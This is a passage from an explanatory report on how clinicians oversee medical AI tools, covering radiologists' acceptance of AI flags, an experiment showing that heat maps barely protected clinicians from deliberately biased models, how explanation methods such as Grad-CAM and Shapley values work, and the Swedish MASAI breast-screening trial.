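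After the tool was introduced, the share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.34 to 5.13 percent. This increase is more than five times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Mortality within a year barely changed, from 11.7 to 11.8 percent. The tool may not have caused the early rise, because the later period includes the COVID-19 pandemic and the share of scans from emergency departments grew from 56 to 75 percent. For the same reasons, the raw death rates can't show that the tool was safe. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to estimate its effects on patients separately, by comparing sites that introduced it at different times.

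### Learning or lost vigilance

Radiologists rejected about 30 percent of the tool's positive results in the first year and about 12 percent by the second, after which the rate roughly stabilised. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Radiologists may have seen how flagged patients turned out and learned that the tool was usually right. They may have developed automation bias and stopped checking carefully. Or the hospitals' incentives may have encouraged agreement, since a radiologist who rejects a flag risks blame if the patient turns out to have a clot.

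As with the loan officer who confirmed nearly every recommendation, we can't tell from the rate alone which explanation is right. Suppose that 12 of every 100 flags are wrong, and that in the first year radiologists reject those 12 along with 18 correct ones. If they learn to recognise correct flags, they will reject only the 12 wrong ones in the second year. If they become careless, they might reject 3 wrong flags and 9 correct ones. The rate falls from 30 to 12 percent either way, but in the second case nine patients receive blood thinners they don't need and nine others go without treatment for a clot.

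To find out which happened, experts could re-examine flagged scans from both years without seeing the AI's result or the original diagnosis. The hospital could then calculate how often radiologists rejected correct flags and how often they rejected incorrect ones. It could also occasionally test radiologists on archived scans with flags known to be wrong, and on other scans without the tool's results, to see whether their unaided skill had declined.

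The hospital would also need to follow the same radiologists over time. On average, a radiologist read these scans for less than two years, so some of those who rejected many flags at first may have left. The tool may have changed as well. If radiologists accepted 18 more of every 100 flags, they should have diagnosed embolisms in about two more of every 100 scans, whether they had learned or become less careful. Yet the share of scans with a diagnosis stayed around 10 percent. A change in the mix of hospitals or in the scans the tool flagged may therefore account for part of the fall. Yearly figures on how many scans the tool flagged at each site would help settle this.

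Follow-up scans provide a little evidence on who was right. When a radiologist had rejected a flag and the patient had another scan within 30 days, both the radiologist and the tool found an embolism on the second scan in 31 percent of cases. When a radiologist had diagnosed an embolism that the tool had not detected, both found none on 54 percent of the follow-up scans. The published statistics imply that these percentages are based on only 26 and 48 patients, respectively. A second scan also can't show for certain what was there during the first, because a new clot may have formed or treatment may have cleared an old one.

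Radiologists with similar agreement rates may also work in opposite ways. The software logged whether a radiologist moved the cursor over an alert to view the AI's image. The quarter of radiologists who did this least viewed the image for 8 percent of alerts, and the quarter who did it most viewed it for 45 percent. Both groups agreed with 81 percent of the tool's positive results. Radiologists in between agreed more often, up to 91 percent. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who viewed the fewest images bypassed the alerts and relied on their own judgement, while those who viewed the most examined the AI's evidence and found reasons to reject it.

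The log is a crude measure, however, because a radiologist can study a scan thoroughly without touching the alert. It also records every viewing as one minute long, probably because of rounding, so it does not distinguish a glance from a careful examination. The observers at Urbanside could see this difference because they were in the room.

### What the job of checking an AI requires

Research on work design, which studies how tasks and responsibilities affect workers, treats checking an AI as a job that can be designed well or badly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) apply an existing model of good work to this job and derive twelve considerations for designers. Several concern conditions that differed between Urbanside's departments. People checking an AI should have a manageable workload and know which tasks are theirs and which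 are the AI's. They need some autonomy in deciding what to check, how and when, and feedback on how well they are doing and whether their corrections have any effect. The work should also draw on a variety of skills, because people who repeat the same simple check become bored and lose motivation.

By these criteria, the lung radiologists had the best-designed task. They could investigate a mark in several ways, each of which drew on their expertise. The breast radiologists had similar skills but too little time and incomplete feedback on how their patients fared. The bone-age radiologists could do little except look at the same X-ray again. The model fits these differences well, but nobody at Urbanside changed the workload or the feedback to see whether radiologists would use their tools differently.

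Faas and colleagues also held workshops with 12 people who had experience grading students' work. The participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the results, but soon found this inefficient and frustrating. They later proposed focusing on borderline or extreme cases, and some groups left the "accept" button out of their designs so that users would not feel they had to judge each answer.

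The radiologists at Urbanside did the whole task themselves for every patient before checking the AI's result, a practice these graders gave up. It provides an independent opinion, but it takes as long as working without the AI, plus the time to check the AI's result.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a field study in which eight university tutors reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students over several months. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the workload manageable and had plenty of freedom, but they described the task as boring and increasingly doubted that it was worth the effort. The researchers used the tutors' comments to change the assistant's behaviour only once during the semester.

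The researchers then improved the software. Tutors liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones, but they remained unsure whether their comments mattered. They also contradicted one another, and one tutor noticed treating the same behaviour as a problem in one chat and as good in another. The tutors had no agreed standard for how the assistant should behave. Faas and colleagues conclude that better software can't supply such a standard, and that the teaching team, the deployer or the provider has to set it and take responsibility for it.

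Both studies were small, and neither measured whether people with better-designed work catch more of an AI's errors. Radiologists also have a clearer standard than the tutors, since a patient either has a clot or doesn't. But they can learn from their own mistakes and the tool's only if the hospital tells them what later happened to their patients.

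## An experiment on clinicians: whether explanations expose a biased model

The tools at Urbanside gave radiologists no reasons for their results, though many researchers and regulators think such tools should. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent or explainable, so that clinicians can review it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the university tested whether explanations work as a safeguard. They gave clinicians advice from deliberately faulty models and showed half of them heat maps meant to reveal the fault. The faulty advice made diagnoses much less accurate, and the heat maps made little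 or no difference.

### How software explains a model afterwards

Heat maps are the most common explanations in medical imaging. They colour the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. The simplest kind shows, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Jabbour and colleagues used a method called Grad-CAM, which works with larger regions. A neural network for images contains many filters, each of which produces a coarse grid with high values wherever a certain pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the score for a diagnosis depends on each grid and adds the grids up accordingly:

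heat = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Aᵏ is the grid from filter k, and its weight αₖ is the average effect on the score of a small increase in the grid's values. Suppose there are only two filters. Over the lower left lung, one grid has the value 4 and a weight of 0.5, and the other has the value 5 and a weight of −0.2. The region's total is 2 − 1 = 1, so it appears warm on the map. If the second weight were −0.5, the total would be negative and the software would leave the region blank. The map therefore shows only what raised the score for a diagnosis.

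Many developers use Shapley values to explain models that take a list of features, such as age and temperature. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its contributors. Applied to a model, the method starts from a base score, which the model gives when it has no information about the person. It then adds the features one at a time and records how much each changes the score. Since the result can depend on the order, the method averages over all possible orders.

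Suppose a model estimates pneumonia risk from two features, fever (A) and cough (B). The base score is 0.2. The model gives 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone, and 0.8 with both.

| Order | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| B first | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The explanation attributes 0.4 to the fever and 0.2 to the cough. These add up to 0.6, the difference between the base score and the final score.

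A second model with the same base score gives 0.6 with fever alone, 0.4 with cough alone and 0.8 with both. In either order, fever adds 0.4 and cough adds 0.2, so the attributions are the same as before. In this model, each symptom adds a fixed amount whether or not the other is present. In the first model, fever alone adds 0.3, cough alone adds 0.1, and the remaining 0.2 appears only when a patient has both. The Shapley method splits this joint effect equally between the two symptoms, so the explanation doesn't show it. The explanation therefore can't identify the model, since any model with the same base and final scores gets these attributions as long as fever alone scores 0.2 more than cough alone.

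This can affect a patient's treatment. Suppose the hospital treats everyone who scores above 0.55, and a nurse discovers that someone recorded the cough by mistake. A doctor who subtracts the cough's 0.2 from 0.8 expects a score of 0.6 and continues the treatment. That is correct for the second model, but the first would now give 0.5, which is below the threshold. A model like Amsterdam's Smart Check, which lists the contribution of each combination separately, would have shown the joint effect.

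Shapley values also get harder to compute as features are added. Two features have four combinations, but 15 have 32,768 and 40 have more than a trillion, so software for larger models usually estimates the values from a sample. The software must also replace any feature it leaves out, often with values from other people's records, and the choice of replacement can change the attributions.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

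An explanation is faithful if it is true to what produced the output. Researchers can test this by changing the input and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. The attributions above pass this test for the second model but fail it for the first, where removing the cough lowers the score by 0.3 rather than the 0.2 that the attributions imply.

A cruder test for heat maps is to replace everything a network has learned with random numbers and draw the map again. If the map stays much the same, it can't be showing what the network learned. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, cite earlier research in which many heat-map methods produced explanations that did not depend on the underlying model. They also cite a study in which heat maps located medical abnormalities less well than networks built for that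 purpose. This second result is harder to interpret. A map may miss an abnormality because it misrepresents the model, or because it correctly shows that the model relied on something else.

Explanations taken from the model's own calculation can also be incomplete. Nicolson and colleagues built a model that estimates the age of a foetus by comparing parts of an ultrasound image with parts of its training images. It used 65 of these reference parts, too many to show a clinician. At first, the four most important accounted for only 42 percent of what went into the model's estimate on average. The researchers raised this to 80 percent by removing weak connections and retraining the model, which still left a fifth unexplained by the four comparisons.

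Large language models can write justifications for their answers, and these can be wrong even when the answer is right. *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters* (Barot, 2024), an article for the French data protection authority, describes a study in which such a model diagnosed patients from medical images. Its diagnoses were often correct and sometimes better than doctors', but it frequently misread the images and then gave flawed reasons for a correct diagnosis. A doctor who noticed the flaws might reject the right diagnosis.

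### Three faulty models and 457 clinicians

In their experiment, Jabbour and colleagues knew what was wrong with their models and chose heat maps that pointed to it, so that unfaithful explanations would not be the obstacle.

The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states, all of whom treated hospital patients. Between April 2022 and January 2023, they read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden and dangerous failure of the lungs to supply oxygen or remove carbon dioxide. Each description included the symptoms, the results of a physical examination and laboratory tests, and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways. A patient can have more than one of these conditions, and they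 call for different treatments.

According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the clinicians judged the first two patients without AI. For the next six, they also saw a model's scores, from 0 to 100 for each disease, and for the last patient, they saw the opinion of a hypothetical colleague. A standard model produced the scores for three of the six patients, and a biased model produced them for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps alongside the scores and 231 to see only the scores. They did not tell the clinicians which model produced the scores.

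The trial's registration, which the website Syfrah reproduces, describes three biases. One model always gave a high score for pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. Another did the same for heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more, and a third for COPD if the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Each clinician encountered only one of these biases, and the standard model scored the other two diseases. Clinicians in the heat-map group saw a heat map whenever a score was above 50, so they saw one with the biased scores. With the age bias, for example, the map highlighted areas of low bone density, which are irrelevant to pneumonia.

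The table shows the share of correct diagnoses. The percentages for the four kinds of AI advice come from *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals, the ranges of changes reasonably compatible with the data.

| Advice | Correct diagnoses | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | |
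| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With a biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps were right 2.3 percentage points more often than those who didn't. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heat maps may have done some harm, had no effect, or helped a fair amount. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left a loss of about four points from the biased model. The study therefore makes it unlikely that heat maps can undo the damage from a biased model, though it does not prove that they are useless.

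The average probably understates how much the clinicians relied on the biased scores. The registration defines accuracy across all three diseases, and only one score was biased. If the clinicians judged the other two diseases as well as before, their accuracy on the third must have fallen by about 34 points. The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. This fits the design, because the biased models gave high scores whether or not the patient was ill. In a hospital, such errors could lead to patients being treated for a disease they don't have.

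The same figures also support showing heat maps. Without them, the model helps by 2.9 points when it works and harms by 11.3 when it is biased, so it does more harm than good if it is biased for more than about 20 percent of patients. With heat maps, the gain is 4.4 points and the loss 9.1, and the threshold rises to about 33 percent. These differences could be due to chance, and adding heat maps to the standard model gains only 1.5 points. But if the differences are real, a hospital that had already decided to use the model would do better to include the maps.

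### Why the heat maps did not expose the bias

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the heat maps showed the model relying entirely on areas unrelated to the illness, and that she and her colleagues had expected clinicians to notice this and ignore the scores.

One difficulty is that a heat map shows which pixels were important, but not what about them mattered. A clinician who saw bright colours over an elderly patient's ribs had to work out that the model was responding to bone density, that bone density indicates age, and that the model was treating age as proof of pneumonia. She could instead have concluded that the model had detected something near the ribs that she couldn't see. Jabbour said the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

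Many participants had little reason to look for bias. AuntMinnie reports that two-thirds did not know an AI model could be systematically biased with respect to patients' characteristics, and that fewer than a third had used decision-support tools before. The participants were also not radiologists, who might have understood the maps better because they read X-rays routinely.

Even a clinician who understood the map learned only that the model's score was worthless, not whether the patient had pneumonia. She still had to disregard a high score she had already seen and make the diagnosis from the symptoms, tests and X-ray. Participants working alone got the diagnosis right 73 percent of the time. The lung radiologists at Urbanside were in a better position because checking a circle on the scan also helped them make the diagnosis.

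The bias was also much easier to see across many patients than in one, because a high pneumonia score for an 84-year-old is unremarkable, but high scores for every patient over 80 are clearly wrong. The participants saw only three patients with biased scores and never learned the correct diagnoses. A hospital could have found the fault by comparing scores with final diagnoses for each age group, as the city and the journalists did with applicant groups in Amsterdam. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish monitoring a system over many cases in this way from correcting single outputs. Jabbour also recommends testing models for bias before hospitals use them.

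The experiment has several limits. The participants read cases online and could not examine a patient, order another test or consult a real colleague, any of which might have led them to question a score. They were also younger than the average clinician. But they faced no urgent calls or waiting patients, and an editorial in *JAMA* predicted that the usual time pressures would make such errors worse. The researchers tested only one style of explanation, the heat map. A sentence such as "this score is high because the patient is over 80" would have been far easier to understand, but it would require software that could identify the feature the model had used, and a heat map does not contain that information.

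The artificial biases were also unusually simple. Jenna Wiens, one of the senior researchers, gives a more realistic example in the university's article. If doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model trained on their records could learn to rate women as lower risk. In that case a heat map might highlight the heart, where a doctor would expect it to, and show no sign of the bias.

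### How much explanations add on average

Jabbour and colleagues tested one kind of explanation on one task. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks, in which people choose among fixed answers. The effects are standardised mean differences, the gap between two groups' average performance divided by the typical spread among individuals. People who received AI predictions with explanations outperformed people without any support by 0.52, but outperformed people who received the same kind of predictions without explanations by only 0.09 (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

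If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.52 means that a randomly chosen person with support scores higher than one without it about 64 percent of the time. A difference of 0.09 means that someone with explanations scores higher than someone with only the predictions about 52.5 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance.

Even this small benefit is uncertain. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning flaws in its design or reporting that could distort the result. The benefit was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, which was not statistically significant. The type of explanation made no clear difference. The effect was 0.11 for explanations that show which features mattered, including heat maps, 0.07 for similar examples, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which describe what would have to change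 for the model to give another answer. Results also varied between individual studies, and explanations helped considerably in a few and did harm in others.

Other reviews are more favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, found that 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnostic performance with explainable AI and four reported no change. But a count of positive studies does not show how large the benefits were or what caused them. In one of the review's examples, neurosurgical diagnosis improved from 82.5 to 88.5 percent with an AI tool that included heat maps. If the comparison is with surgeons working without AI, the predictions alone may have produced most of that gain, as Haag's figures suggest.

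Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.53 on a scale similar to Haag's, and the improvement was larger in studies where the AI gave an explanation. This doesn't contradict Haag's result, because Vaccaro and colleagues did not compare the same AI with and without explanations, and the studies with explanations may have used better models or more suitable tasks. They describe this part of their analysis as exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. In the experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone, by 0.35. If explanations reliably helped people judge when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves, that gap would probably be smaller.

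### When explanations help and when they mislead

*Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) describes the plausible mechanism behind the case for explanations, in which experts compare the explanation with what they know, accept the output if the two agree, and correct it if they don't. The paper reports that experts do better with explainable AI than with a black box. The mechanism works only if the explanation differs noticeably when the model is wrong, the expert can recognise the difference, and checking takes less effort than doing the task again.

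Language models seem well suited to this because they can explain a diagnosis in ordinary medical terms. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 difficult cases from short descriptions and images. Some worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. Radiologists who received the step-by-step argument were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those working alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

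This is one of the largest benefits of explanation in recent research, but part of it may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it gave a step-by-step argument and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the advice was correct, the step-by-step format still did better. They found no significant effect when they looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. This second comparison is fairer, but it has fewer cases and leaves out those in which the advice made the most difference.

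The researchers' figures on wrong advice give little support to their conclusion that the step-by-step arguments helped radiologists notice and correct mistakes. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step argument 30.4 percent of the time and the plain diagnosis 30.6 percent of the time. The wrong answers were not always for the same cases, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives no sign that the arguments made errors easier to catch.

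The list of five diagnoses made matters worse. When its first suggestion and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists adopted that suggestion 80 percent of the time. That is surprising because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one idea too early. The correct diagnosis was first on the list in 65 percent of cases and somewhere on it in 80 percent, so in three of the 20 cases the radiologists could have found it further down. Perhaps the list looked as though someone had already considered the alternatives.

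Persuasive text can have a similar effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who saw explanations written by a language model relied on its predictions more than those who saw only the predictions. Much of the increase occurred when the predictions were wrong, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, note that an explanation can be persuasive without giving much evidence that the prediction is dependable. The review of medical imaging found that explanations raised clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, but greater trust is a poor measure of success because it also rises when people are persuaded of something false.

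People who know less about a task may gain more from explanations. Nicolson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Gaube in which explanations helped clinicians who did not specialise in reading X-rays, but did not significantly improve the specialists' results. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a 2025 study, tested people without medical training on radiology reports. When both their first judgement and the AI's prediction were wrong, seeing the explanation moved them towards the right answer. This can happen if the explanation draws attention to useful evidence that the model has misinterpreted. But non-specialists are less able to recognise a bad explanation. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* summarises research in which explanations supported less experienced staff, who nevertheless risked relying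 on the AI too much if its limits were unclear.

How easily an answer can be checked probably matters as much as the reader's expertise. Gaube and colleagues argue that whether people catch an AI's errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the people are, and whether they can do anything about them. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it. But Barot points out that a person would usually have to repeat the reasoning behind a numerical score to evaluate it and propose a better one. Explanations may also add little on some tasks. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), most of the gain in visual reasoning came from the AI's prediction, and additional kinds of support did not differ significantly in their effects.

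An average can also hide opposite effects on different people. Nicolson and colleagues had nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician estimate the age of foetuses by eye from 65 ultrasound images of the head, although sonographers normally take measurements. Without the model, they were wrong by an average of 23.5 days. The error fell to 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw comparison images as an explanation, though this second drop could be due to chance. Six participants did better with the explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four did worse, by up to 4.6. Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit. Everyone saw the explanations last, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

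These participants relied on the model too little, the opposite problem from the clinicians in Jabbour's study. The model's error was only 9.4 days, so most of them would have done better to copy its estimates. Even with explanations, they ignored estimates better than their own more often than they followed worse ones. One reported that the explanations had made them lose interest in the model's estimates and stop looking at them. Another found it interesting to see how the model reached its estimates, but had the largest increase in error of the ten participants.

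Explanations may also help people decide which tasks to leave to an AI. In the two experiments of *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts could either make a prediction themselves or hand it over. Before starting, some of them received an explanation of the AI's overall logic, so they did not have to check a separate explanation for every case. These experts became better at judging their own ability, and as a result handed over more tasks and did so more effectively.

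People can also learn when to trust a model without being told how it works. Barot suggests telling them what data it was trained on, how often it was wrong in tests, and which tasks it does less well. She describes an experiment by Mozannar and colleagues in which people became better at deciding when to leave a question to an AI after practising on examples chosen to show where it was reliable and where it was confidently wrong. Similar practice on a few patients over 80, followed by the correct diagnoses, might have revealed the bias in Jabbour's pneumonia model. One of Nicolson's participants, who had not found the explanations particularly useful, wanted only to know that someone had proved the algorithm accurate.

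## Breast cancer screening: relying on a tool that is tested but not explained

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, tested whether an AI tool could take over part of the work of breast cancer screening. The tool scores each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, for the risk of cancer but gives no reasons for its scores. With the tool, radiologists found 29 percent more cancers than without it, and the screening unit needed 44 percent fewer readings. The trial strongly supports the view that people can rely on a tool they don't understand if someone has tested it properly, but it also shows that such a test leaves many questions unanswered.

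### How a score replaced the second reader

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. According to an earlier analysis, the second reader finds about one more cancer for every 2,300 women, but many countries don't have enough breast radiologists. MASAI's designers wanted to use a second reader only for the women most likely to have cancer.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that 106,106 women came for routine screening at four sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022, and only 172 declined to take part. Once a woman's images were ready, a computer assigned her at random to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. The radiologists knew which group each woman was in, but the women did not.

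In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The program also marked suspicious spots on examinations that scored 8 or higher. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but were told to read the images before switching on the marks. They were also supposed to recall every woman in the top 1 percent for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

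The Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical had trained and tested Transpara on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. Transpara is opaque in two of the ways Burrell describes, because its neural network is too complex for anyone to read and the company does not share its code. A radiologist can check a mark by looking at the spot, as the lung radiologists at Urbanside did, but a score of 4 gives her nothing to check. Because of the score, no second radiologist routinely looked at the images of about 92 percent of the women in the AI group.

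### More cancers found, with fewer readings

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main outcome. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found by screening. The table's interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

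| | Reading with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The researchers did not measure how much time the tool saved. If a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, as Lång and colleagues assume, 48,444 fewer readings would save about 970 hours.

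The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate of interval cancers up to 20 percent higher with AI than with standard reading. The rate was 12 percent lower, with a confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial therefore narrowly met its target, but it did not show that the tool reduces interval cancers. Lund University announced the result as "Fewer missed cancer cases". The AI group did have 11 fewer, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Women in the AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types, 43 compared with 59, which chance could explain too.

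Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent. The researchers calculated it by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by the total of those and the interval cancers, which came to light in the two years after screening. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the women were assigned at random, about the same number in each group should have had cancer. Most of the additional cancers found at screening would therefore probably not have come to light within two years. They raise the sensitivity figure whether or not finding them helps the woman. Some would have turned up at a later screening, perhaps at a more dangerous stage. Others might never have harmed the woman, and finding those is overdiagnosis, which leads to needless treatment.

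*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, interprets the additional cancers as a sign of real benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Hernström and colleagues also found no increase in lowest-grade in situ cancers, which have not invaded the surrounding tissue and may never do so. But 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, the grade that usually grows most slowly. The next screening round should help to settle the question, because fewer advanced cancers should appear in the AI group later if the tool found dangerous ones early.

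### What the trial tested

The software was only one part of what MASAI tested. Radiologists knew the score before they looked, which may have made them more alert to high-risk images and less inclined to recall women with low-risk ones. They also had the marks, the second reader for high scores, and the instruction about the top 1 percent. The trial can't show how much each of these contributed. Hernström and colleagues mention two studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which radiologists used AI differently and found only 4 to 5 percent more cancers. The smaller increase may be due to worse software or to less effective ways of working.

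The result depended on the radiologists' judgement. In the trial's first analysis, which covered about 40,000 women in the AI group, the tool placed 490 examinations in the top category. Radiologists recalled 189 of these women, 136 of whom had cancer. If the radiologists had followed the tool and recalled the other 301 as well, false alarms in the group could have risen by about half.

The way radiologists used the tool may also have changed during the trial. The AI group's advantage in cancers found rose from 20 percent in the first analysis to 29 percent in the final one. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists grew used to the tool and trusted it more as they learned the outcomes of the women they had recalled. Some of the increase may also be due to chance. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could eventually lead to over-reliance, and a trial with 20 months of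 screening can't rule that out.

The trial also doesn't show that the tool would perform the same elsewhere. Transpara's makers had calibrated it so that about a tenth of examinations would receive each score, but in the first analysis 21 percent scored 1 and only 7 percent scored 10. The cut-off therefore sent fewer women to a second reader than the calibration implied, and at another clinic it might send more. Google had a similar problem when it tried its mammography tool at 12 sites in England's health service. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the live data differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold had to be recalibrated.

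Updates raise the same difficulty. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 on past mammograms from Norway. The new version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1 percent for the old one, but both versions gave it to about 45 percent of interval cancers. The update seems to be an improvement, but a clinic that installs it is no longer using the tool that MASAI tested, and can learn whether the change is for the better only from a comparison like the Norwegian one.

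### The case for testing instead of explaining

The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine has never met the standard of explanation that many people demand of AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed this theory was false. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful testing deserves more trust than a convincing account of why something should work, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice".

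London also reinterprets the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. In his view, the model correctly predicted who would die under normal care, and the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needs care. He would prevent such mistakes by restricting each system to the task it has been tested for. However, somebody has to notice that the task has changed, which is easier with a readable model.

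MASAI fits London's argument well because it compared the tool with normal practice and followed the women for two years. But the argument applies only to tools that have passed such a test. Babic, Gerke and colleagues point out in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (*Science*, 2021) that most medical AI devices in the United States had reached the market through a procedure that usually requires no clinical trial. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because a screening tool's scores can change with the X-ray machine or the software version, while an aspirin tablet contains the same substance in every hospital and every year.

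Babic and colleagues object specifically to explanations that a second algorithm produces by imitating a black box. These explanations may not be faithful, and they may give users "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the tool works. Changing a few pixels can also produce a quite different explanation. Babic and colleagues want regulators to ask instead for clinical trials of higher-risk devices, and to examine how well a device performs when its intended users operate it. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, published two years later, supports their warning, because heat maps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. But it also counts against leaving everything to the clinician's judgement, since clinicians who saw only scores did no better.

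Pedeferri (2021), in *Against Interpretability*, summarises Maya Krishnan's argument that nobody has defined "interpretability" clearly enough to make it a requirement. It might mean understanding a prediction, the process that produced it, or the justification for it, and understanding one doesn't guarantee understanding the others. For example, a person who answers a question by describing how her neurons fired has given a cause but no reason to believe her. Krishnan adds that people want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as reliability and fairness, and that there may be other ways to reach them.

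MASAI's results support her argument on reliability but are less helpful on fairness. The tool's advantage in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density. But the researchers did not record race or ethnicity, although up to 35 percent of the population invited to screening had an immigrant background, so the trial can't show whether the tool works equally well across racial and ethnic groups. Reaching a goal such as fairness without explanations requires someone to collect the relevant data. Pedeferri agrees that the terms need sharper definitions, but still thinks explanations are important for assessing systems and for protecting people's right to know how others judge them.

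*AI and the expert* (Ross, 2022) compares relying on opaque AI with relying on a specialist. A patient can't assess her doctor's reasoning without years of training. She trusts the doctor because medical schools and licensing boards have checked the doctor's competence, and the boards can withdraw a licence. Ross thinks AI could earn trust in a similar way, through certification and agreement among independent models built differently and trained on different data. Ross proposes asking whether the decision matters ethically, whether a transparent process could do the task equally well, and whether the benefits outweigh the harms of failing and of not doing the task at all.

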